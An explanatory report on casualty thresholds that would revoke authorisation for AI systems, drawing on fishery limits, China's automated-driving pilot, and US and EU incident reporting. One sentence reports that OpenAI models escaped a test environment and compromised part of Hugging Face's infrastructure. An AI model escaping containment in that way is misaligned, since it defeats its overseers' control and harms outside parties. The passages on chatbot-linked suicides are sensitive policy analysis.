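# Casualty thresholds that automatically revoke deployment approval for AI systems

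## What a casualty threshold is and how the rule works

A casualty threshold is a number of deaths or injuries, fixed in advance, that triggers a set consequence for a system's authorisation, the official permission to operate or sell it. In the strictest version, an AI system loses its authorisation as soon as casualties reach that number, without an official having to decide.

Suppose a city gives a company a permit to run delivery robots on its pavements, on the condition that the permit ends if the robots cause three deaths within twelve months. In February a robot knocks a cyclist into traffic, and the cyclist dies. In June a pedestrian trips over another robot and dies. When the city confirms a third death in October, the company has to clear its robots off the streets that day, even if its engineers have already found and repaired the fault.

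The condition leaves a lot open. The pedestrian may have been staring at a phone, the cyclist may have died in hospital weeks after the crash, or the company may have replaced half the fleet with a newer model over the summer. Someone has to decide beforehand how such cases count, and a workable rule needs six parts: the harm it counts; an attribution test for whether a casualty counts against the system; the number of casualties and the time window; the scope of the withdrawal (one software version, one model, one company or a whole class of systems); the consequence; and how the system can return to operation.

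### The six parts at work

Rules this strict are rare, and one of the clearest examples protects sea turtles. Boats that fish for swordfish off Hawaii with shallow-set longlines also catch turtles, and in 2019 US regulations allowed the whole fleet 17 physical interactions a year with loggerheads and 26 with leatherbacks. The fleet reached the loggerhead limit at 9:50 a.m. on 19 March, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's closure notice, *Pacific Island Fisheries; Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery* (2019).

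| Part | Delivery robots (invented) | Hawaii fishery, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Deaths | Physical interactions between fishing gear and loggerheads |
| Attribution test | A robot caused the death | The gear belonged to a permitted vessel on a shallow-set trip |
| Number and window | 3 in any twelve months | 17 in a calendar year |
| Scope | One company's whole fleet | Every vessel in the fishery |
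| Consequence | The permit ends | Gear out of the water at once, no more shallow-set fishing north of the Equator |
| Way back | A new application | The closure expires at midnight on 31 December |

The choice of harm largely determines how early the rule can act. Deaths are easy to define but, for most systems, rare. Injuries come sooner and in larger numbers, but the rule must then specify how severe an injury has to be to count. A regulator could also count near misses, events that caused little or no harm but could easily have caused much more. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* lists four kinds of harm under "serious incident": a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Combining these into one total would require someone to weigh harms such as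 power cuts against deaths, which is a good reason for a threshold to count only casualties.

All casualty thresholds are based on harm that has already happened. Many other thresholds in AI policy are based on forecasts, so they can apply before anyone is harmed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, proposes limits on the expected harm of releasing a model, estimated separately for each way of releasing it. Under its calibration for cyberattacks as of June 2026, giving the public access to the most advanced models through a programming interface exceeded the acceptable range, and internal use by the company was the only option clearly below it.

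A rule can attribute harm to a system broadly or narrowly. The EU definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm, so under similar wording the pedestrian with the phone would probably count. If the rule required the robot to be at fault, the same death might not count. The turtle rule avoids most of this problem because contact with the gear is enough. It also helps that government observers sail on every vessel in the shallow-set fishery and do the counting, whereas few AI systems have an independent observer.

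The number can be as low as one, as in China's pilot scheme for automated driving. The window over which casualties are counted matters as much as the number. A rolling twelve-month window would count two deaths in December and one in January together, but a calendar-year window would not. Short windows are more vulnerable to chance. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance*, which covers the monitoring of US transplant programmes, argues that splitting patient outcomes into smaller groups makes it more likely that a run of bad luck falls in one evaluation period and looks like bad practice.

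The scope of a revocation depends first on what the authority approved. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorisation can cover a single identified vehicle or every vehicle of a described type, and the minister has to describe the type so that one safety assessment holds equally for all of them. Software updates complicate this, since a fleet may receive a new version every few weeks. If a revocation covers only one version, the company can carry on with a near-identical successor. If it covers a whole class, companies are penalised for casualties their rivals caused, as happened in Hawaii, where the closure applied to every permitted vessel, whether or not it had touched a turtle.

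The consequences of crossing a threshold range from a duty to notify to loss of authorisation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. In the transplant system, a programme whose results cross a set threshold gets a performance review.

Drafters seem to neglect the conditions for resuming operation more than any other part of the rule. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from several jurisdictions and found that only seven contain any binding requirement to stop, and none fully explains when operation may resume.

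### Counts and rates

The robot permit and the turtle limit both use an absolute count. A rate instead divides casualties by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred, measured in units such as miles driven, doses given or user-years. Suppose two robot companies each have three deaths in a year, one over 2 million miles and the other over 200 million. Both reach the count of three, but the smaller company's rate is 1.5 deaths per million miles, 100 times the larger company's 0.015.

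A limit of *k* casualties over an exposure of *E* is equivalent to a limit of *k*/*E* on the casualty rate. A fixed count therefore becomes stricter as the system is used more. For example, a company that doubles its mileage has to halve its deaths per mile to stay under the same count.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the rule's purpose. A count is the right measure for capping total damage, since a loggerhead population loses as much when a large, careful fleet catches a turtle as when a small, careless one does. To judge whether a machine is more dangerous than whatever it replaces, the regulator needs a rate and a benchmark rate to compare it with, often the human one. The UK Parliament took the second approach to automated vehicles, requiring the minister to draw up safety principles that aim for a level of safety equal to or better than that of "careful and competent human drivers".

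Some regulators already tie an authorisation to a rate. In the United States, the federal health agency certifies the regional organisations that recover organs from people who have died. Under a rule it published in December 2020, summarised in *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics*, the agency divides each organisation's donors by the number of hospital deaths that could have led to a donation, does the same for transplanted organs, and sorts the organisations into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier receive a notice of decertification, and a better performer replaces them unless they win an appeal. The rule measures missed donations rather than casualties.

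Casualty rates are unreliable when exposure is small. One death in a company's first 10,000 miles gives a rate of 100 deaths per million miles, which is nearly useless as a forecast. A rate rule therefore usually needs a minimum exposure before it applies, and another safeguard has to protect the public until then.

### Suspension, revocation and recall

A suspension withdraws an authorisation temporarily, while a revocation withdraws it in a way that only a new approval can reverse. A recall is a duty to repair, replace or take back a product already in use, and it may leave the authorisation unchanged. In aviation, a grounding is an order that stops an aircraft type from flying.

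Statutes do not always use these terms this way. In the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers returning it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A company could therefore withdraw a system while existing customers continued to use it. In California, a "revocation" need not be permanent. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, its rules for driverless cars, requires the department to lift a revocation, just like a suspension, once it is satisfied that the manufacturer has dealt with the deficiencies. In practice, a revocation may be much like a suspension with no end date.

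The California department can also take steps short of either, such as cutting the size of a fleet, shrinking the area or hours in which it operates, or requiring a human test driver in the car. A threshold could trigger any of these steps, and a rule-maker might prefer several thresholds with increasingly severe consequences to a single one that revokes approval.

### Automatic triggers and the power to act

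An automatic trigger is a condition that produces its consequence without a further decision on whether to act. People still have to confirm that the condition has been met and carry out the consequence. In Hawaii, observers reported the turtles, the regional head of the National Marine Fisheries Service determined that the total had reached 17, and the agency notified the permit holders, who had to pull in their gear immediately. The agency skipped the usual public comment because it said it "has no discretion to take other action".

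Most powers over AI systems are discretionary. In Britain, the minister "may" vary, suspend or withdraw an automated vehicle's authorisation if satisfied that a requirement of the authorisation has been breached, that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or that it no longer meets the self-driving test. A death can be evidence for one of these grounds, but even five deaths would not oblige the minister to act. Under the ordinary procedure set by the UK Parliament, the minister must also give notice with reasons and consider the company's reply before acting, although suspicion of a ground is enough for a suspension while an enquiry runs. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and its permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

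California's rules follow the same pattern. The department may suspend or revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes that the regulations don't define this phrase.

A rule that says a regulator "shall" act is not necessarily automatic. Perez cites a Texas provision under which the state department shall suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict an automated vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operational condition. The department has a duty to act, but it must first judge what counts as safe and then choose among the four responses. By contrast, a rule that ends a permit after three deaths in twelve months leaves the city no discretion once it has attributed the deaths to the system.

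People still exercise discretion, but mostly when they write or rewrite the rule. Eighteen months after the Hawaii closure, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020) cut the annual leatherback limit from 26 to 16, added limits for each fishing trip, and removed the annual loggerhead limit, which had triggered the closure.

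### No authorisation, nothing to revoke

A casualty threshold can revoke an authorisation only where one exists. In California, manufacturers cannot deploy driverless cars on public roads until the Department of Motor Vehicles approves their application. Medicines need approval before sale, and aircraft need certificates before they fly. Many AI systems need no such approval. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) complains that companies can put AI into hospitals and financial markets with little more than their own assurances and informal audits. This is overstated for AI inside products that already need approval, such as many medical devices, but reasonably accurate for general-purpose chatbots and software agents. Saparning proposes a digital certificate for each deployment, limited to a stated use and jurisdiction, which the issuer could suspend or revoke after a serious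 incident. Saparning does not specify a number of casualties that would trigger revocation.

The gap is widest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up voluntary government access to these models before release, but stated that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Some frontier AI laws include casualty figures, but in definitions and not as triggers for withdrawal.

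Governments can still stop a system that never had a licence. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. According to Perez, access returned in stages by 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass that had prompted the order. The episode involved no casualties, and the models had no deployment approval that could be suspended. A casualty threshold for such models would need either a new licensing system or a consequence other than revocation, such as an automatic order to stop offering the service.

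Supporters of a fixed number hope it will be fast, predictable and hard for a company or its political allies to bend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) asks for something similar in AI companies' own safety policies, which it says should leave "as little discretion as is reasonably possible" at the moment of decision. Opponents expect false revocations, which remove systems that are acceptably safe, or missed dangers, which leave systems in use that are too dangerous. They also expect companies to find ways around the number, and they object that it acts only after people have died. Randolph and Rotenberg make this last point in *The AI Red Line Challenge* (2024), where they say a safety agency should not be "waiting for the bodies to pile up" and praise a US ban on lawn darts that came after just a few deaths.

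## China's threshold for automated driving

China's pilot scheme for automated cars removes a system if it causes a crash that kills one person or seriously injures at least three, provided that the automated car's side bears main or greater responsibility. The manufacturer then has to switch the automated driving function off. The rule is in Part 4 of *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, a trial guide to approving automated cars and letting them onto public roads. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the ministries responsible for policing, housing and transport launched the pilot in November 2023 and set out its detailed rules in the guide.

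The pilot is for cars with Level 3 or Level 4 automation that are ready for mass production. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions but needs a person who can take over when alerted, while a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without help. A law-firm commentary on the launch notice, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), explains that a model needs product approval before its cars can join the road trials, and that each manufacturer applies together with an operator.

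The operator registers the cars, buys at least 5 million yuan of accident liability cover for each one, puts a trained safety officer in every driver's seat and has other staff monitor the fleet remotely. The companies must also ensure that the automated function works only on roads the city has opened to the pilot. Switching a system off is much easier in such a small, closed fleet than in thousands of privately owned cars.

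In December 2025 MIIT approved the first two Level 3 models, one from Changan for use in Chongqing and one from BAIC for use in Beijing. Both approvals belong to this pilot, so the exit clause should apply to them. No crash appears to have triggered it so far.

### Two tiers

A lower tier, in item 22 of Part 3, can suspend a system before it kills anyone.

| | Suspension (Part 3, item 22) | Exit (Part 4) |
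|---|---|---|
| Events that count | Three traffic offences worth at least three penalty points each, or two crashes | One crash with one death or at least three serious injuries |
| Attribution test | The system was the reason; for crashes, the car's side also bears equal or greater responsibility | The system was the reason, and the car's side bears main or greater responsibility |
| Period | Since registration | None given |
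| Who acts | Police may notify the city, which must then investigate | No authority named |
| Consequence | If the city finds a safety hazard, every car with the same model and version of the system stops using it | The manufacturer switches the function off, and the operator changes or cancels the cars' registration |
| Way back | Repairs, a report to two ministries and an official assessment | None given |

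The exit clause applies to each crash separately, so a system that seriously injured two people in each of ten crashes would never trigger it. The lower tier counts events cumulatively and doesn't require casualties. Two collisions that only dented doors could be enough to trigger it if the police found the automated cars at least equally responsible.

It is less clear how the lower tier counts offences. The period starts on the date of registration, and police register cars individually, so the count appears to run separately for each car. If so, a hundred cars with the same faulty software could each accumulate two serious offences without any reaching three. The guide also lets the parties to a minor crash settle between themselves if only property was damaged and nobody disputes the cause. Such a settlement may leave no police finding to count.

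The police have two other grounds for notifying the city, neither with a numerical threshold: an offence or crash with a considerable impact on the public, and what they judge to be a serious safety hazard. These grounds could cover the hundred faulty cars, but only if someone noticed the pattern and chose to act on it.

The lower tier defines its scope more precisely than the exit clause does. A suspension covers one model and version of the system, but a manufacturer can't easily avoid it by releasing a near-identical version, because MIIT's guide requires ministry approval for every software update that affects the automated driving function. A suspended version can return only after an assessment confirms that the hazard is gone. The exit clause requires the function to be switched off in "the corresponding vehicles" (相应车辆), a phrase the guide doesn't define. It could mean the cars in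 one operator's fleet or every pilot car of that model.

### From a fatal crash to an exit

If a pilot car in automated mode kills a cyclist, the safety officer must stop, help the injured and call the police. If the officer doesn't call, the operator's monitoring staff must. Within two hours, the manufacturer and the operator must upload video covering at least the last 15 seconds before the crash and the first 5 seconds after it, though the clip can be shorter if the system turned on or off within that time. The operator must send details of the crash to the local monitoring platform within 24 hours. Within three working days, the two companies must give the police their own report, with data on the system, the surroundings and what the safety officer was doing.

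The police then assign responsibility under ordinary traffic law, generally as full, main, equal, secondary or none. They can impound the car and commission technical tests, and after a death they lead a deeper investigation with other government departments. If the cyclist had run a red light and the police found both sides equally responsible, the death would not end the pilot, but it could still count as one of the two crashes in the lower tier.

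A finding of main responsibility isn't enough to meet the threshold, because the automated driving system must also have caused the crash. But the safety officer has to watch the road and take over when the system signals, or whenever the car is in a situation unsuitable for automated driving. If the system misses a cyclist and the officer has four seconds to brake but doesn't, the manufacturer can blame the officer. MIIT's guide has no rule for dividing the cause between the system and the officer.

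Under the guide, the police penalise the safety officer for traffic offences according to the normal rules, and turn to the companies only if they can establish that the system caused the offence. This probably keeps some offences out of the lower tier's count, since the officer is easier to penalise and the police may never examine whether the system was at fault.

Part 4 contains no "may", so the authorities seem to have no choice about the exit once the police have made both findings. But the guide doesn't say who declares the exit or set a deadline, and the findings could take months. It also doesn't require the system to stay off in the meantime. Officials who want to stop a system sooner have to use the lower tier or a general power in Part 4, which lets the ministries and their provincial counterparts suspend a pilot when they see a safety risk. Another provision lets them end a pilot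 over any "serious problem", even without a casualty.

### Withheld crash data

The companies hold most of the evidence about what the system did, and a manufacturer with damaging footage might prefer not to hand it over. Item 17 of Part 3 discourages this by making a party responsible for the crash if it doesn't supply the required data, or supplies it late without a good reason. The police therefore don't need to prove what the missing footage would have shown.

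The penalty settles only the responsibility part of the attribution test. The exit clause also requires the system to have caused the crash, and missing data could leave the cause undetermined. The guide doesn't specify whether the party that withheld the data bears full or partial responsibility.

Other provisions of MIIT's guide close much of this gap. An operator that fails to supply crash information must stop running its cars until the city assesses its corrections and restores its place in the pilot. A manufacturer that conceals facts or submits false material can lose its place altogether, regardless of how many people were hurt. A company would therefore usually do better to hand over damaging data than to hide it, unless it expected not to be caught.

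### Road-test rules

China had a casualty threshold before the pilot. National rules for road tests from 2018 required authorities to cancel a test permit if the test vehicle was mainly or fully responsible for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone, or wrecked a vehicle. One serious injury was enough, whereas the 2023 guide requires three.

Cities and districts have since written their own rules, and some use a company's crash record to decide whether it can expand. To run paid trials in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, a company must have driven at least 30,000 km in earlier trials within China, or 10,000 km in automated mode within the district. It must also meet conditions on traffic offences and crashes. These rules took effect in May 2026, according to the English-language reference guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

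Shanghai's new measures, in force since 30 October 2026, work very differently from the national exit clause. Article 25 requires an immediate stop and a report after certain serious crashes or events. An earlier consultation draft, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, listed the triggers in what was then Article 26:

- a crash sets off an airbag
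- a crash sets off another single-use restraint, or a device that protects pedestrians and cyclists
- someone is injured or killed
- the event has an impact on the public.

Under the draft, the company had to stop at once, report the crash within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days.

The first three triggers need no finding of fault or cause, so the company doesn't have to wait for the police. Airbag deployment is a particularly useful trigger because it is hard to dispute and happens in many crashes that kill nobody. However, the rule also stops companies whose cars weren't at fault, such as when a car is hit from behind at a red light. That is easier to accept for a temporary stop than for a revocation. The draft article didn't specify whether one car or a whole fleet had to stop, or when driving could resume.

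For longer interruptions, the Shanghai draft relied on the judgement of a joint group of city departments. The group could summon a company after its vehicle caused a crash, and had to suspend the company's activities if the company then refused to make corrections or made inadequate ones. The group also had to end a trial after a "serious" crash, but the draft gave no number of deaths or injuries that would make a crash serious.

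### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxi companies mostly operate under local rules like Shanghai's, so the national pilot's exit clause would not normally apply to them. In December 2025, a robotaxi hit pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province, and local authorities investigated. Even if the clause had applied, this kind of crash, which seriously injures two people and kills nobody, would not have met its threshold.

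About 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan. A mass stall can strand passengers and block traffic without killing anyone, so it would not trigger a threshold based on deaths. The pilot's lower tier might not apply either, unless the police treated the disruption as an offence with a considerable public impact or decided that the cars were a serious hazard.

Regulators responded without applying any threshold. On 14 April 2026, departments of the industry, police and transport ministries held a joint meeting on road tests and pilot applications. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the departments ordered local authorities to examine their trials in light of recent safety incidents and correct any problems. Regulators also reportedly froze new permits that month.

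It is unclear whether the freeze has ended. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists regulatory changes from May to November 2026, and none of them lifts a freeze. But local governments kept introducing rules for new trials. Pingshan's rules for paid trials took effect in May, Xinjiang adopted region-wide testing measures in September, and Shanghai followed in October. These governments would have had little reason to write the rules if they expected the freeze to last, although a city can publish a procedure without granting permits under it.

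The April response was broader than any automatic action under the pilot guide. It covered the whole country and didn't require a death or a finding of fault. But it was also much less predictable for companies, which apparently had no published condition to meet before permits resumed. Under a fixed rule, a careful company in another city would have known whether a stall in Wuhan affected it.

Shanghai's final measures partly address the problem of stalled cars. If a highly automated car with no safety officer on board breaks down during a test, the company has to send someone to the scene within 15 minutes. The consultation draft had allowed two hours. The measures also limit each remote safety officer to three cars, even with special approval.

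### The draft national law

A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give automated cars a permanent legal basis. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, first considered the draft on 25 August 2026, and public comment closed on 26 September. The draft had not become law as of late November. Its separate chapter on automated vehicles contains no casualty threshold.

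Article 101 instead requires the police ministry to organise safety assessments of automated driving functions with other departments. If a system poses a road safety risk, the authorities order the manufacturer or importer to suspend or end its use, and to recall, repair or replace the product as the law requires. Whether they would have to do so is open to interpretation, because the Chinese sentence uses neither "shall" nor "may". An unofficial English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, has "shall order", while *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* has "may order". On either reading, officials would decide whether a risk exists and how severely to respond.

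The draft is stricter than the pilot guide on attribution, at least for traffic offences. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for offences committed while the automated function was on. Under Article 97, a company that thinks the function had nothing to do with an offence would have to prove it. In the pilot, the police have to establish that the system caused the offence before they can hold the companies responsible instead of the safety officer. If the pilot's lower tier used the draft's rule, more offences would probably count towards its limit of three.

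The draft is weaker on crash data. Article 98 would let the police retrieve data from the car and require the manufacturer to cooperate, but under this chapter, failing to provide the data would no longer automatically make a company responsible for the crash. Other rules partly make up for this by helping investigators and injured people obtain evidence. A mandatory national standard for data recorders in automated cars took effect in January 2026, and in September the Supreme People's Court confirmed that courts can order companies to produce complete crash records.

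The drafters may have left out a number because a limit of one death, though workable for a few closed fleets, would be far too strict for the large-scale use of automated cars that the government plans. A September 2026 plan from nine central agencies calls for such use by 2030, with a safety record substantially better than that of human drivers. The drafters could have used a casualty rate and a human benchmark instead. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027, already includes such a benchmark for approval, requiring systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Neither that standard, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises it, nor the draft law sets a casualty rate at which a system would lose its approval.

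## Counting casualties and attributing them to an AI system

A casualty enters a regulator's tally only if someone notices it, links it to the AI system and reports it, and an authority then decides that it counts. Losses at each step compound. Suppose people notice 90% of the deaths that a system contributes to and link half of those to the system, the company reports 80% of the linked cases, and the authority counts every reported case. The tally then includes 36% of the deaths (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), so a limit of 50 takes effect only after about 139 people have died.

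How many casualties go uncounted depends on the product. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the van behind it, which is following too closely, swerves and kills a motorcyclist. The robotaxi touches nobody, but its cameras record the crash, the police come, and the company knows within minutes.

In the other case, a man with a long history of depression talks to a chatbot most nights for four months. It gives him the number of a crisis line several times, but on other nights it agrees with him that nothing will improve. He kills himself an hour after closing the app. The company has the conversations but doesn't know he is dead, and nobody who knows about the death can connect it to the chatbot unless his family finds the conversations.

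### Four attribution tests

| Test | Question | Robotaxi crash | Chatbot suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in use | Was the system running at the time? | Counts | Counts if the window is a day, but not if it is 30 minutes |
| But-for cause | Would the person have lived if the system had acted differently? | Counts, since the van swerved because of the braking | Nobody can tell |
| Legal fault | Did the company breach a legal duty? | Probably doesn't count, because the van was too close | Depends on a court, perhaps years later |
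| Statistical excess | Have more people died than a baseline predicts? | No answer for a single crash | No answer for a single death |

The system-in-use test is quick to apply and leaves little room for dispute. It suits cars fairly well, since a crash happens at a definite moment and the car's records show whether the system or a person was driving. Chatbot use has no such moment, so the rule-maker has to choose how long after use a casualty still counts, and that choice largely determines the total.

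But-for causation can count deaths that should not be held against a system. Suppose a robotaxi brakes, a van swerves to avoid it, and a motorcyclist dies. Under a but-for test, the death counts against the robotaxi whether it braked for a bag or a child. A legal fault test avoids this by counting the death only if the braking was unreasonable, but establishing fault takes longer and relies on liability law, which courts developed to decide who pays. China's exit clause for automated cars requires both fault and causation.

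The statistical test compares total deaths. If human drivers would have been involved in five deaths over the fleet's mileage and the robotaxis were involved in two, there are no excess deaths, regardless of what happened to the motorcyclist. This is the only one of the four tests that takes into account the deaths a system prevents. It requires reliable exposure data and a fair baseline, and it cannot show which deaths the system caused.

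### Crash reports in the United States

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated cars since 2021. The current version of its order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems (Level 3 and above) and Level 2 driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but the driver must stay fully engaged.

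Under the order's system-in-use test, a crash qualifies if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. A company must therefore report a crash even if the system handed back control a second before impact. The test doesn't require proof of fault, and the car itself needn't hit anything if its braking, steering or acceleration allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The company in the invented case would have to report the motorcyclist's death.

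The deadline depends on how serious the crash is:

- Within five days of learning of it, companies must report any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deploys. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle has to be towed also qualifies.
- By the 15th of the following month, they must report other automated-driving crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. Cheaper ones qualify too if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

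Under the order, an allegation is enough to start the reporting period, even if it comes from a news story or a lawsuit and the company hasn't checked it. If an injured person later dies, the company has to update its report by the middle of the month after it learns of the death. The order applies no matter how long after the crash the person dies, whereas US fatal-crash statistics include only deaths within 30 days. A casualty threshold would have to specify such a cut-off. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reporting, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

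The reports still fall well short of what a casualty threshold would need. Several organisations asked for changes when the order's paperwork came up for renewal, but NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) kept the current form. Companies don't have to report near misses or mileage, and without mileage no one can calculate a casualty rate from the data. No independent body verifies the reports, although NHTSA compares them with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. The agency argues that verification would slow down an early-warning system. That is a fair defence of a system for spotting defects, but it would be a weak one if a report could end a company's authorisation.

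NHTSA acknowledges on its crash-data page that companies recorded Level 2 assistance as automated driving, and vice versa, under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order. A threshold that applied only to automated driving would therefore have counted some Level 2 crashes and missed some automated-driving crashes.

The agency expects reports of about 5,400 automated-driving crashes and 3,700 Level 2 crashes each year. It uses the reports to choose which crashes to investigate. No official decides whether a particular death counts against a system, so the process doesn't produce a tally of deaths attributed to each system.

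### Serious incidents in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm can mean a life-threatening injury, a hospital stay, a temporary loss of a bodily function or a serious psychological disease. This definition is much broader than the range of injuries most people would count together with deaths.

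The guidance uses a but-for test with a fairly low standard of proof, which is met if the harm would probably not have happened without the incident or malfunction. The cause can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a patient is injured because a doctor relied on that reading. The European Commission would exclude harm from unexpected use or unexpected user mistakes, but not from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. Late-night conversations about despair are surely foreseeable for a popular chatbot, though its provider could dispute that.

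Providers must report a death within 10 days of becoming aware of it, and most other serious incidents within 15 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for an incident that breaks EU law across several countries. The first report can be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, so a software fix made before then could be a breach.

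Neither invented case would fall under Article 73. Motor vehicles and aircraft have their own EU rules. For AI medical devices and AI that helps run critical infrastructure such as electricity or road traffic, the draft guidance limits Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already require reports of physical harm. A single European count of deaths involving AI would require merging several registers with different definitions.

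Ordinary chatbots are not usually high-risk systems under the Act, but providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, which could alert them to some deaths linked to chatbots. In late 2025 the institute found no public information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

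In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases.

The timetable for Article 73 itself is less clear. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it may produce few reports before then.

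### Suicides among a billion users

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. If a chatbot has a billion users who resemble the world population, about 90,000 of them will die by suicide each year, or about ten an hour, even if the chatbot has no effect. A rule that revoked the chatbot's authorisation after 50 suicides among its users would be triggered in about five hours.

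Narrowing the definition of use does not help much. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. Suppose the rule counts only people who had such a conversation in the week before they died. Even if their suicide risk were only average, there would be about 135 such deaths a year, and the count would pass 50 in under five months. Their risk is surely far higher, so the count would pass 50 sooner. The rule would also penalise a chatbot because desperate people turn to it, even if it talks many of them out of suicide.

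A statistical test could miss hundreds of suicides a year caused by a chatbot. Suppose 90,000 of its users would be expected to die by suicide each year anyway. If the deaths are independent, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of √90,000, or 300. An increase would have to reach about 500 deaths a year before a regulator could distinguish it from chance at the usual 5% level, even with a perfectly known baseline. A 1% error in the baseline amounts to 900 deaths. In practice the error would be larger, because suicide rates differ several-fold between countries and chatbot users aren't a random sample of any country's population. Lonely or depressed people may use chatbots more, which would produce an excess that the product didn't cause.

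A chatbot could cause 50 deaths a year, or 300, without detectably changing the total. Even if a regulator established that there were 500 extra deaths, it couldn't tell which of the 90,500 deaths were the extra ones.

The remaining option is to prove causation case by case. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. According to their complaint, the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

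The dispute in *Raine* is about what would have happened without the conversations, so both sides can cite the same ones as evidence. Many cases will never reach a verdict. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old from Florida, along with several other families' cases. A settlement normally contains no finding on cause or fault. If a threshold required such a finding, these deaths would not count, and a company approaching its limit would have a strong reason to settle, so a limit of 50 proven deaths might never be reached.

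### A stress test of ten incidents

Gomez's team at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, tried out a set of counting rules on actual cases. In Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the question is when an AI incident should lead to an international response. That is a milder consequence than revocation, but it raises the same problems of attribution and adding up. Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

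1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs escalation before anyone confirms harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its system?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should treat them as one?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach the top two of five severity levels?
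6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a weakness that others share?

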